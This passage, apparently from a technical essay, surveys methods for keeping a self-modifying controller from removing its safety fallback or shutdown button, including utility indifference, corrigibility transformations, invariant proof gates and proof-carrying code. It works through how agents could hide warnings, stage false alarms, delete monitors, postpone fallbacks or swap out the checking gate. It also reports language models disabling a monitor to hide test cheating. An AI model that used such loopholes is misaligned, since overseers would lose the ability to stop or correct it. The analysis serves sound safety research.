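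A machine is sometimes right to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the child an off switch. Designers also can't make the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no idea what its operators want is of little use to them. Its uncertainty has to match the evidence, so it shrinks as the machine learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the button is their robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide whether to act. The plant controller could do this with years of operators' logs. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise makes deference depend on what other information is available, as well as on calibrated uncertainty and a human whose interventions are rational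 enough to be informative. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that systems must represent uncertainty in order to defer, but adds a preference structure that gives shutdown commands strict priority over all other tasks.

The reply applies better to a button than to a pressure monitor, because the off-switch game depends on a human who looks at the proposed action and judges it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the switch-off is random, the robot never strictly prefers to wait. An automatic trigger lies between these cases, since it depends on the pressure but nobody judges the case at hand. The designers' decision to install it is still informative. They gave up 2 units for a monitor that fires once in a thousand lifetimes, which makes sense only if they value the prevented damage at 2,050 units or more. A controller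 could draw this conclusion and keep the fallback if it is uncertain about $d$, but not if its axioms already fix $d$ at 1,000.

### Mistakes in how the machine learns its goal

To give a Gödel machine an uncertain utility function, the designers would have to write down the possible goals, the probability of each, and a rule for what counts as evidence. Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 that this moves the problem to the rule. In an example they call "overly simplistic", a machine must maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, whatever that turns out to require. The programmers believe they can always correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The machine has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist being switched off, because that would stop it from giving people the drugs.

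In the plant, the designers might tell the controller to learn $d$ from the company's insurance claims. Most people beyond the fence never file a claim, so the controller becomes confident that $d$ is about 1,000 and deletes the fallback. If the designers protest, the controller's estimate doesn't change, because under the rule they wrote, only insurance claims are evidence about $d$.

Fading deference does no harm if the machine has learned the right goal, since by then it knows what the operators would have said. It will learn that goal if the true goal was among the possibilities and the learning rule leads to it. But then the designers need to get the learning rule right without a fallback to cover mistakes in it, and they had the same difficulty with a fixed $u$. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes a similar point about the off-switch result, which depends on an agent that already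 tries to optimise a human's utility. Building such an agent is itself a difficult open problem.

Carey turned the objection into a numerical game. A machine chooses between a safe action, worth 1 unit to the human, and a risky one, worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. The human knows which outcome the risky action would have and advises the machine. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer's sign error makes the machine value the bad outcome at 54 instead of −50. Both outcomes of the risky action then look better to it than the safe action, so it takes the risk whatever the human advises. The error coincides with the bad outcome in 5 percent of cases, which contributes −2.5 units to the human's expected result. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected result is negative however the human plays. Adding a shutdown button changes nothing, because the faulty machine ignores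 it. The machine remains uncertain about the human's utility, but neither possibility it considers gives it a reason to stop.

Testing the machine first may not reveal such a fault. Carey describes a machine that watches a human for a trial period and takes over only if it has predicted the human's choices accurately. But its model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. It predicts perfectly, passes the test, and then always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the machine will never obey an instruction to shut down.

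Carey concludes that the theorems about uncertain machines are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". In his game, the human can secure 0.9 units on average if the programmers hard-code the machine to obey the button, since the human can then recommend the safe action and press the button if the machine disobeys. The advantage disappears if the machine can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey notes that even a machine compensated for shutting down might do this, because it could gain slightly by using the button's physical or computing resources for something else. In the plant, the monitor's 2 units of computing time would be such a gain.

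## Writing the fallback into the utility function

The plant controller deletes its fallback when the fallback's drawbacks outweigh its benefits under $u$. Designers who want to keep the utility gate can try to change $u$ so that losing the fallback always lowers utility.

The simplest repair is to penalize deleting the monitor. If the reward axioms subtract 1,000 units for it, the deletion that gained 1.05 units now loses 998.95. Soares and colleagues considered similar penalties, such as for blocking access to a shutdown button or building new agents without one, and found them generally unsatisfactory. A shutdown still lowers the machine's utility, so the machine still has a reason to look for actions that the penalty's definition misses. For example, the penalty doesn't apply to a controller that keeps its monitor but reads the gauge on only one cycle in a hundred. If the designers penalize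 that too, the proof searcher can still try other candidates.

Soares and colleagues argue that code that runs such a search seems dangerous even if its programmers expect the search to fail. A Gödel machine runs such a search continuously. Soares and colleagues compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

### Two utility functions and a button

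Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that would give the machine no reason to search for loopholes in the first place. Their model has three steps. The agent takes an action $a_1$, then makes an observation $o$ that shows whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then takes a second action $a_2$. The programmers supply two utility functions. $U_N$ is their first and possibly flawed attempt at describing the normal task, and $U_S$ rewards shutting down. The agent maximises a combination, $U$, which should meet five requirements:

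1. After a press, the agent shuts down.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press.
4. It builds sub-agents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises $U_N$.

The fourth requirement is inheritance. The button can also represent an automatic trigger, because the model requires only an observation that should cause a shutdown.

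The obvious way to combine the utility functions is to use $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does. Suppose shutting down after a press earns a fixed reward, $c_{high}$. At the plant, normal operation is worth 100 units and the operators press the button with probability 0.1. The controller could hide a warning from them, which rules out a press, or stage a false alarm, which raises the probability of a press to 0.9. Either action lowers normal utility by 1 unit.

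| Reward for shutting down, $c_{high}$ | Carry on | Hide the warning | Stage an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 99 | 54.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 99.9 |
| 200 | 110 | 99 | 189.9 |

The controller hides the warning when the reward is 50 and stages an alarm when it is 200. Soares and colleagues prove that both failures are general. If an agent can give up utility to make a button press less likely, it will do so when the reward is low enough. If it can give up utility to make a press more likely, it will do so when the reward is high enough. They consider the second failure potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button may deliberately cause harm to get the programmers to press it.

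In the example, the controller refrains from manipulating the operators only if the reward lies between 90 and about 100.1 units. If manipulating them lowers utility by only 0.1 units, the range shrinks to between 99 and about 100.01. The range also shifts with the value of normal operation. If a new contract raises that value to 120, a reward of 100 is too low and the controller hides the warning again. Designers would have to know the value of normal operation in advance, and they would need more precision the less manipulation lowers utility.

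### Utility indifference

A machine can calculate the right reward for itself. This is the idea of utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues adapt from work by Stuart Armstrong, one of their co-authors. They add a correction term, $f$, to the shutdown case:

$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{without a press} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{after a press} \end{cases}$$

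$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

The first part of $f$ compensates the agent for the normal utility that it loses by shutting down. The second part subtracts whatever it expects to earn from the shutdown. After a press, the expected value of $U_S$ cancels against the second part, and only the first part remains. The expected utility of $a_1$ is therefore the same with or without a press:

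$$E[U;\, a_1] = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1]$$

The agent won't give up any normal utility to make a button press more or less likely. It also obeys the button. Because $f$ does not depend on $a_2$, the best second action after a press is the one that maximises $U_S$.

But $U_S$ no longer affects the choice of $a_1$, the step at which the agent builds successors or rewrites itself. Let $v_N$ be the expected normal utility of a first action if the button is not pressed, and $v_S$ its expected shutdown utility if the button is pressed. In their sixth theorem, Soares and colleagues show that the agent prefers whichever action has the higher $v_N$, no matter how small the gain or how large the loss in $v_S$.

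Suppose the plant controller is about to rewrite its valve software. One version obeys shutdown commands. The other leaves out the code for this and runs slightly faster.

| | Obeys shutdown | Ignores shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility, $v_N$ | 10 | 10.01 |
| Shutdown utility, $v_S$ | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction, $f = v_N - v_S$ | 10 | 1,000,010.01 |
| Expected utility after a press, $v_S + f$ | 10 | 10.01 |

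The second version, which ignores shutdown, loses a million units of shutdown utility, but $f$ rises by the same amount to compensate, leaving only the gain of 0.01. The controller therefore expects 10.01 units from this version and 10 from the one that obeys, whether or not anyone ever presses the button.

A utility gate makes this comparison. If $u$ contains the correction term, the target theorem for the faster version reduces to $10.01 > 10$, and its proof needs no axiom about how likely a press is or how much harm an unstoppable plant would do. Without the correction, the controller would have kept the shutdown code as long as it put the probability of a press above about one in a hundred million. The correction term therefore removes the controller's reason to keep the button working, along with its reason to tamper with it. Soares and colleagues write that such an agent would not accept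 "even the slightest inconvenience" to preserve its shutdown behaviour, including when it rewrites its own source code.

The correction fails in a second way. The agent maximises normal utility conditional on nobody pressing the button, so it can gain by controlling when the button is pressed. In an example by Soares and colleagues, a coin toss gives the agent 10 units for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the only outcome without a press is heads, so its expected utility conditional on no press is 10. The agent therefore prefers to build the arm, as if pressing the button after tails could prevent tails.

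Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix this second fault. They consider the loss of shutdown behaviour harder to fix, because compensation is central to the method. Armstrong's version avoids that loss, but it still leads agents to act on what look like false beliefs and to take bad gambles. The fourth and fifth requirements are also in tension. An agent that maximises $U_N$ exactly until a press cannot use any resources to keep its successors stoppable. An agent told to keep them stoppable above all else might waste its resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

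### Holtman's safety layer

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) claims to meet all five requirements with a layer that designers can add to any utility-maximising agent. He developed it using a simulated car factory that runs for 25 time steps. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 units each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 unit each. People can press a button to stop petrol production, after which every new petrol car loses 2 units. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later. If it doesn't lobby, they press it after step 6. Without the layer, the agent lobbied for delay at every level of lobbying power in the simulation, and at the highest levels people never pressed the button.

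When the button is pressed, Holtman's correction gives the agent a reward equal to the value of continuing in normal mode minus the value of what it will do after the press. With this correction, the agent never lobbied. The method resembles utility indifference, but Holtman places the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent's actions can change it. In the 2015 model by Soares and colleagues, the reward function is outside that world, so the agent can't affect it. Holtman argues that this is partly why they found no incentive to preserve shutdown behaviour.

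Suppose that an agent with the original post-press reward function would earn 100 units after the press, while an agent with an altered function would earn only 60 by the original standard. Holtman's correction subtracts 100 in both cases, so altering the function loses 40 units. The 2015 version would subtract only 60 from the altered agent, so the change would lose nothing. Holtman proves that, if a press has any chance of happening, his agent prefers keeping its post-press reward function to an otherwise equal action that materially changes it.

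This protects the goal of shutting down but not the means, such as the valve software in the plant. In another run, an outside process threatened to disable electric-car production, which the agent would need after the press. The agent refused to give up one car to stop the process, because losing that production would lower both its utility after the press and the amount the correction subtracted. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 units whenever the agent's post-press utility would fall below 5 units, and with that penalty the agent gave up the car. But the penalty only protects that minimum, so if a working fallback is worth 80 units under the shutdown function, a rewrite could reduce it to 6 without triggering the penalty.

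The charge also determines which successors the agent builds. The agent with the charge was offered a second petrol line, with or without a stop function at the same price, and chose the one it could stop because unstoppable petrol cars would lower its earnings after the press. A line that makes only petrol engines would not lower them, since the reward function counts finished cars, so none of the simulated agents would have a reason to give that line a stop function. Here Holtman relies on the expectation that advanced agents will prefer sub-agents they can stop and put to other work. That is plausible for a flexible machine in an uncertain world but unproven, and a plant that makes one product for decades may never need to put its valves to other work.

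Holtman's results also assume a world that is not actively hostile. In one simulation, a visitor offered the agent extra petrol cars if it deleted its correction. The agent turned down four cars and accepted six. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 units for any change to the reward function. Each car is worth 2 units, so the agent now turned down 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. With a much larger penalty, the agent might devote extensive resources to protecting its reward function from giant meteorites, or pay off anyone who made even a weak threat to alter it. A utility gate would likewise allow a rewrite that removed the fallback if the gain in utility were large enough, whereas a separate proof obligation would block it regardless of the gain.

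Disabling the button must also lower normal utility, and the plant fails this condition because deleting its monitor saves 2 units. When disabling the button reduced that step's car production by 1 percent, the agent left it alone, but when disabling it raised production by 1 percent, pressing or disabling the button became the best choice. Holtman suggests making interference require more resources, for example by having an operations centre send signed permission messages and treating their absence as a button press. The machine would then have to forge messages or steal a key to keep running.

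In the revised version of his paper, Holtman acknowledges a remaining failure. An agent can provably satisfy all five requirements, plus a sixth he added about maintaining the equipment needed for shutdown, and still do some "lobbying for other reasons".

### Separate scores in order of priority

Another approach is to stop trading the button against the task at all. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, splits the utility function into five scores:

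1. deference, which rewards waiting for human approval;
2. keeping the off switch usable;
3. truthfulness;
4. low impact, which penalizes actions that close off future options;
5. the ordinary task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of scores, $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, with gaps between the weights large enough for the safety scores to override the task score. In Nayebi's basic game, the agent can act at once and disable the off switch, wait for approval, or switch itself off.

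The priority order comes from finite weights, so it depends on the task score being limited. Suppose the task score lies between −10 and 10 and the weights are 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1. These weights satisfy Nayebi's conditions if the smallest possible impact penalty is one point. Acting without approval changes the deference score from 1 to −1, which loses 86 units. In return, the agent could gain at most 44 from truthfulness, 21 from low impact and 20 from the task, a total of 85, so it waits for approval. But if the designers were wrong about the limit and the task score can range from −12 to 12, the possible gain rises to 89 and the agent is no longer guaranteed to wait.

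While the limit holds, this is stronger than the deference in the off-switch game, which weakens as the machine becomes more certain or its operators make mistakes. Nayebi's agent waits even for a human who makes mistakes, because its utility function scores deference separately, regardless of how good the human's answer is.

Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round and does not address successors. A later theorem covers many rounds and lets the agent start new processes, but it defines that action so that each new process receives an exact copy of the five scores. The theorem therefore assumes inheritance as a restriction on what the agent can build, rather than deriving it from the agent's utility. A Gödel machine has no such restriction, because *switchprog* can be any program. The designers would have to make the gate check that every rewrite copies the scores, and the gate would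 then no longer judge rewrites by utility alone. Copying the scores would not preserve the hand-over code either, because Nayebi's agent has no such code. The rules of the game carry out a shutdown as soon as the human chooses one.

The guarantee over many rounds is also limited because a violation now could lead to later rewards that outweigh the immediate loss. The safety margins must therefore exceed the most that later rewards could add. According to Nayebi's appendix, raising the weights can achieve this for all the margins only if the discount factor is below a threshold of at most one third. With a factor of one third, a unit of reward ten rounds away counts for about 1/59,000 of a unit today. A plant controller that plans over decades would have a higher discount factor, so it would need the reward clipping that Nayebi proposes for such agents.

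Errors in the scores weaken the guarantee further. Nayebi bounds the probability of a violation by a multiple of the error. With the weights above, an error of at most 0.01 in the total score still allows up to a 9.3 percent chance of a violation in a single round. The bound grows quickly over many rounds, and with a discount factor of 0.3 and ten rounds it contains a factor of about 72,600. The bound is zero if the axioms define all five scores exactly and the agent plans perfectly, but designers who use learned estimates would need extremely accurate ones for the bound to rule anything out.

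### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a method that starts by giving an agent a way to refuse shutdown without penalty, then rewards the agent for not using it. An agent that accepts correction is usually called "corrigible". The method treats a shutdown as one kind of update to the agent's goal.

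Each action gains an extra bit, with 0 for refusing updates sent through designated channels and 1 for accepting them. Since refusing is free, the machine has no reason to pay for any other way of blocking an update. The method then estimates $Q_G(s, a_0)$, the long-run value under the original goal of taking action $a$ in state $s$ while refusing updates. The new reward is

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1]$$

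where $\delta$ is a small bonus for accepting. The new goal is myopic, meaning that the machine maximises only this immediate reward. It still acts sensibly in the long run because $Q_G$ already contains a long-run estimate. It also receives the reward when it selects an action, before the action has any effect, so changing its own goal cannot increase that reward.

Suppose the plant controller can either run a batch directly or first cut the wire to the shutdown button, and that cutting the wire lowers utility by 3 units. Let $\delta$ be 1.

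| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Run the batch, refuse shutdown | 100 | 100 |
| Run the batch, accept shutdown | 60 | 101 |
| Cut the wire first, refuse shutdown | 97 | 97 |
| Cut the wire first, accept shutdown | 97 | 98 |

The controller runs the batch under both goals, but it refuses to shut down under the original goal and accepts shutdown under the transformed one. *Corrigibility Transformation* proves that the transformation works for almost any original goal and does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update.

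The result depends on cutting the wire reducing utility. If the controller instead removes a monitor that uses 2 units of computing time, the last two rows of the transformed goal become 102 and 103. The best choice is then to remove the monitor and "accept" a shutdown signal that can no longer arrive. This fits the formal definition of corrigibility, which requires only that making the goal immune to updates would never change which actions are best. Here the controller removes the monitor either way. The paper points out that blocking updates must reduce utility at least slightly, and that an agent may prevent its own shutdown as a side effect of something else. For a fallback that uses resources while it runs, the transformation can even be worse than an ordinary utility function that counts enough damage, because it values each action as if the machine would refuse the shutdown anyway.

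The basic theorem does not cover successors. An extended version lets the machine refuse updates to its successors too, and subtracts a penalty for any action that creates an agent without the same property. The penalty must exceed the whole range of $Q_G$, so that no gain can outweigh it. The proof also assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. For the near future, the paper suggests approximating this list with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. On a Gödel machine, the list would have to contain every *switchprog* that leads to a program without the fallback, even if only after several further rewrites, and designers who could write it would have little need for the rest of the construction.

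The experiments tested whether agents accept shutdown and updates, but none involved self-rewriting. In the first, a simulated agent had to cross two tiles on the way to its target. Each tile sent a shutdown signal 90 percent of the time, one through the designated channel and one outside it, and the agent could disable either tile with a button. The researchers trained each version of the agent 64 times. With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted the designated shutdown in 89 percent of the runs, close to the maximum, while the other versions did so in less than 10 percent. The version most relevant to fallback modes was unable to refuse shutdown. Because it had to obey the signal, it had a reason to stop the signal from arriving, and it pushed the button that disabled the designated tile in 63 percent of the runs, and in 80 percent when that tile was the only one active.

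In the second experiment, agents collected fruit and received an update if they picked unripe fruit under supervision. In one setting, the transformed agent accepted 98 percent of the updates and the standard agent 5 percent. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well, but agents with that reward often ignored ripe fruit beside them and looked for supervised fruit to get an update. Soares and colleagues had predicted that a shutdown reward set too high would cause this failure.

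In the third experiment, the researchers gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected cheating. When the models learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73.4 percent of cases. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1.0 percent. The models still cheated about as often, as expected, because the method leaves the original task in place. The result is encouraging, but it shows how these models respond to a written instruction, since none of them had a utility function that the researchers could rewrite.

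### Making shutdown the main goal

These constructions all try to make the machine neutral about shutdown or willing to accept it. Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, instead considers making shutdown the machine's primary goal and the useful task secondary. Soares and colleagues treat a desire for shutdown as a failure, but Conitzer uses it by making the button hard to reach. The machine works inside a deliberately weak inner sandbox (a restricted computing environment), and the button lies just outside it, within a much stronger outer sandbox. A machine too weak to reach the button does its task, while one with dangerous abilities uses them to escape the inner sandbox and switch itself off. For example, designers worried about unrestricted web access can set up a website that shuts the machine down as soon as the machine visits it.

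A Gödel machine with this utility function would have no reason to delete its shutdown routine. But it can rewrite all of its software from the first step, so if the routine were part of $p$, the machine could call it at once and the plant would never run. The button would have to depend on something the machine cannot bring about just by rewriting its software.

Conitzer acknowledges that the idea has weaknesses. Before switching off, the machine might build other powerful systems to make sure it stays off, and these would have no reason to stop when it does. It might also delay its shutdown while it improves the chances of success. A machine whose goal is to press the button may find a way to press it and keep running, while one whose goal is to be off may find a destructive way to get there. Conitzer suggests combining the goals so that the machine must shut down by pressing the button.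 He also worries that the operators might respond to a shutdown by restarting the machine in a stronger sandbox, and keep doing so until the safety valve no longer works.

### Weights, definitions and predictions

A utility gate can protect a fallback only through the weights, definitions and predictions in $u$, and the designers can get any of them wrong. The definition of a shutdown is the least settled. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent halfway through constructing a building when the shutdown signal arrives. Immediately giving up control of its heavy machinery may endanger people nearby, but taking down what it has built would require parts of the agent to keep running for hours or days. In Holtman's example, the agent has founded and subsidised a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines for the agent's cars. After the signal, the agent would probably end the subsidy,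 but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club or stop the members from starting another with their own money. Holtman suggests that designers define $U_S$ as quickly accepting an authorised new goal, so that people can decide how to stop each activity when the time comes.

That suits a shutdown button that a person presses. An automatic fallback has to act before anyone can send a new goal, so its safe state must be in the axioms from the start. Suppose the plant's designers define the safe state as a feed rate of zero and give it an enormous weight. A rewrite that closes the feed valve but no longer opens the vent satisfies this definition and saves a little computing time. The machine can prove that the rewrite raises utility and that the fallback, as $u$ defines it, still works, even though the pressure already in the reactor can't escape.

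## Making the fallback a separate proof obligation

The plant's designers can also leave $u$ as it is and change the gate. Under an invariant gate, the machine has to prove both the target theorem and that the new program has a property $I$, the invariant, before it runs a *switchprog*. $I$ might be that the software still brings the reactor to its safe state whenever the pressure passes the limit. The machine doesn't run a rewrite without a proof of $I$, even if it can prove that the rewrite is worth a million units.

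### The induction

Let $p_1$ be the initial software and $p_2, p_3, \ldots$ the programs that follow it, one for each rewrite. The designers prove $I(p_1)$ before they start the machine. From then on, $p_n$ may hand over to $p_{n+1}$ only if it has proved the target theorem and also

$$I(p_n) \rightarrow I(p_{n+1})$$

If everything the machine proves is true, $I$ holds for $p_2$ because it holds for $p_1$, for $p_3$ because it holds for $p_2$, and so on through any number of rewrites. This argument assumes that the axioms are true and, less obviously, that every $p_n$ still contains the gate.

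A penalty in $u$ gives weaker protection because a large enough gain outweighs it, as the offer of extra cars did for Holtman's agent. Under the invariant gate, no number of cars would be enough, because $u$ does not appear in the second theorem. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent that even counts a very large gain against a rewrite. If a self-modification gains more than a set threshold, the system holds it for review instead of activating it.

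The two methods also differ in how they handle unforeseen rewrites. Everitt and colleagues observe that a utility function could easily penalize every self-modification, but that it may be hard to write one that allows only beneficial changes. A penalty may not cover an unforeseen rewrite, but the invariant gate blocks it until the machine proves that the new program still satisfies the invariant.

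The machine still has a reason to look for loopholes in $I$, because the monitor still lowers $u$ by 2 units. It will adopt any program that satisfies $I$ as worded and recovers some of those units.

### Three invariants and five rewrites

The simplest invariant is that the fallback's code stays unchanged, which the gate can check by comparing files. *Infinity Machine* has such a rule for its kernel, the protected core of the software. The system rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a kernel file before it grades the edit.

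A behavioural invariant is more flexible. It requires that, until the next rewrite, every trigger leads to the safe state within $k$ steps:

$$\forall t:\ \text{Trigger}(t) \rightarrow \exists j \leq k:\ \text{Safe}(t + j)$$

This allows the machine to install a faster monitor, but a carelessly stated invariant also holds for programs with no fallback. If the machine has proved that its controller never lets the pressure pass the limit, the fallback never triggers, so a program without one satisfies the invariant too. The machine can then produce both required proofs and delete the fallback. To prevent this, the designers have to state the invariant for every possible sequence of gauge readings, including those that the environment axioms rule out.

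Software could still satisfy the invariant by never requesting a gauge reading. The repaired invariant therefore requires the program to read the gauge on every control cycle and, within $k$ steps of any reading above the limit, to send the commands to close the feed valve and open the vent. The machine can prove this invariant from the hardware axioms and the program text. Engineers still have to make sure that the valve and the vent respond to the commands.

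The phrase "until the next rewrite" also allows a machine to keep postponing the fallback. Suppose $k$ is 100 and the machine rewrites itself 90 steps after the pressure passes the limit. The new program reads the gauge and starts its own count of 100. A machine that did this every 90 steps would satisfy the invariant and never open the vent. To prevent this, the gate can refuse all rewrites while a trigger is pending, or it can require the new program to open the vent within the steps that remain.

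A hereditary invariant extends the behavioural invariant to every later program and every system the machine builds. The table shows which invariants still hold after five rewrites of the plant's software. Even where an invariant holds, the gate accepts the rewrite only if the machine finds the proof.

| Rewrite | Code unchanged | Safe state within $k$ steps, until the next rewrite | Same for all later programs and systems built |
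|---|---|---|---|
| A faster planner | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Deletion of the fallback | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Code kept but never called | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| A new helper that ignores the trigger | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| A utility gate in place of the invariant gate | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The faster planner should pass under any sensible rule, but the amount of proof work depends on the rule. The code-unchanged rule requires no proof, but it blocks the planner too if the monitor's tests are spread throughout the planner, as they are in the programs of Eberhart and colleagues. For the behavioural invariant, the machine has to prove that the planner never writes to the fallback's storage and that the monitor still runs on every cycle. The hereditary invariant requires much more, because the planner may decide what the machine builds, and the machine then has to prove that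 the planner will never have it build a controller without a fallback.

The helper in the fourth row is such a controller, built to run a second reactor. The first reactor's fallback still works, so the behavioural invariant holds. The machine might even build the helper through an ordinary action of its problem solver, without any rewrite for the gate to examine. The hereditary invariant covers this case because it restricts everything a program will do, and the designers have to prove it for $p_1$ too. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) puts the check on actions, requiring each of an agent's tool calls to carry a checkable proof that every modelled effect of the call preserves an agreed contract. An order for a new controller would then need a proof that the controller has a fallback.

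*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) sorts changes to present-day agents in a similar way. A "safe refactor" preserves all of a program's effects and checks, while a "safe narrowing" gives the program less authority. An "effect expansion" requests authority that the program doesn't have, and a "control-path weakening" removes or bypasses a required check. The faster planner is a safe refactor, and replacing the gate is a control-path weakening. The experiment used records that already stated the effect of each change, so it tested whether a system can enforce these categories. On a Gödel machine, the second proof has to work out the effect from the code, which is harder.

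### The closure condition

The last row of the table is the most dangerous, because the machine gains from it. Deleting the fallback is worth 1.05 units if $u$ counts 1,000 units of damage. Suppose replacing the invariant gate with a utility gate takes computing time worth 0.05 units. The two steps together then gain 1 unit, and the target theorem for the replacement includes this gain. The behavioural invariant doesn't block the replacement either, because the fallback still works when the new program starts. After that, the machine needs only a utility proof to delete the fallback.

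The invariant therefore has to cover the gate as well as the fallback. This is the closure condition, and designers can meet it with a stronger invariant, $J$:

$$J(p) \;\leftrightarrow\; \text{the fallback works in } p, \text{ and } p \text{ starts } p' \text{ only after proving } J(p')$$

$J$ appears in its own definition, which is possible for the same reason a program can contain its own description. The induction now works. If $J$ holds for $p_n$, then $p_n$ started $p_{n+1}$ only after proving $J(p_{n+1})$, so $J$ holds for $p_{n+1}$ if the proof is sound. Designers who trust the axioms can accept this argument, but the machine itself runs into the Löbian obstacle when it tries to draw the same conclusion about its successors. For $J$ to cover helpers, "starts" has to include building another system and switching it on.

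$J$ still allows the machine to install a faster version of *check()*, as long as the new version also requires a proof of $J$. The gate also includes the axioms, which Schmidhuber's machine may replace or supplement. With one false axiom about the new program, the machine could "prove" anything about the fallback, so any new axiom has to follow from the old ones. The problem solver can also be a learning algorithm that changes its behaviour by adjusting stored numbers, without running a *switchprog*, so the proof of $J$ has to hold for every setting that the learning could reach.

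Protecting the text of the gate is not enough either. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a program can replace the part of itself that carries out its modifications while remaining a working program at every step:

1. It writes the new code into its storage as passive data.
2. It redirects a pointer so that control passes to the new code.
3. It overwrites the old code, which no longer runs.

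A rule that forbids changing the old gate's bytes blocks only the third step, and by then nothing calls the old gate.

Researchers on present-day agents have reached similar conclusions. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that reward design, monitoring and sandboxing are incomplete if the agent controls the layer that decides which self-edits to accept. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that a change to the improvement mechanism may invalidate earlier verification. The system in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) meets the closure condition by excluding the checker from self-modification. Its agents rewrite their own tools for finding proofs, but they cannot edit the fixed runtime that contains the checker, which is written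 in the proof language Lean. This is simpler than proving $J$, but the agents can never improve the checker.

### Loops and proof-carrying code

Programmers have used the same induction for decades to prove properties of loops. They choose a statement, show that it is true when the loop begins, and show that each pass preserves it. A sequence of rewrites can be treated as a loop, with each accepted rewrite as one pass.

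Often the statement of interest is too weak to prove by induction. Take a loop that replaces $x$ with $x + y$ on each pass, starting from $x = 0$ and $y = 1$. Here $x$ never becomes negative, but knowing only that $x$ is nonnegative before a pass doesn't guarantee that it is afterward, since $x = 0$ and $y = -1$ would give $x = -1$. Each pass does preserve the stronger statement that neither $x$ nor $y$ is negative. Moving from $I$ to $J$ strengthens the invariant in the same way, with the gate in the role of $y$.

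*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) uses such invariants to let a computer run programs from untrusted sources. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy. The supplier writes a program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. One case study uses a hand-optimised routine that adds up the integers in a list. Its loop invariant is that one register holds a properly formed list and another holds an integer. The proof shows that this is true on entry, that each pass keeps it true, and that the routine returns an integer.

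The supplier does the difficult work of finding the proof, and the owner only checks it. If somebody tampers with the program or the proof, the check usually fails, and if it succeeds, the altered program is still safe. The owner has to trust only the checker and the soundness of the policy. The owner's computer also derives the statement that needs a proof from the program it has received. An invariant gate should do the same, because a proof searcher that could choose the statement might submit a valid proof about some other program.

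In Necula's arrangement, the supplier has no access to the checker, so the method doesn't need a closure condition for the checker. A Gödel machine does need one, because the same program produces and checks the proof, and a rewrite can alter the checker.

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, apply the idea to agents that extend their own software. They wrote the runtime in Lean, and a change that breaks one of its proved properties does not build, however useful it would be. An agent can write new tools for itself, but a tool cannot do anything that the agent lacked permission to do. The paper also lists what each guarantee does not cover. For example, one theorem shows that an agent's file tools cannot name a path outside its own directories, but it applies only to the text of the path. A file inside those directories can be a link to somewhere outside them, so the runtime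 has to check for links as it runs. The plant's designers would need a similar list, starting with the valve, the vent and the gauge.

### Provably safe systems

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending proof-carrying code to most of the infrastructure that a powerful AI could misuse. Hardware would run a program only if it came with a proof that it meets a specification. Laboratory machines, drones and chip factories would check compliance with formal "provable contracts" before acting. AI systems would write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof-checker. People would have to understand the specification and the checker, but the checker can be short. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for the Metamath proof system.

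If the specification demands a fallback, a Gödel machine on such hardware could rewrite all of its software and still be unable to run a program without one. The closure condition is then met because the checker is not part of $p$. Tegmark and Omohundro conceded in 2023 that AI could not yet verify code well enough for their plan, but it has since come closer. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes an agent that searches for a faster program together with a Lean proof of its correctness. In one example, the new program runs more than 4,000 times faster than the original.

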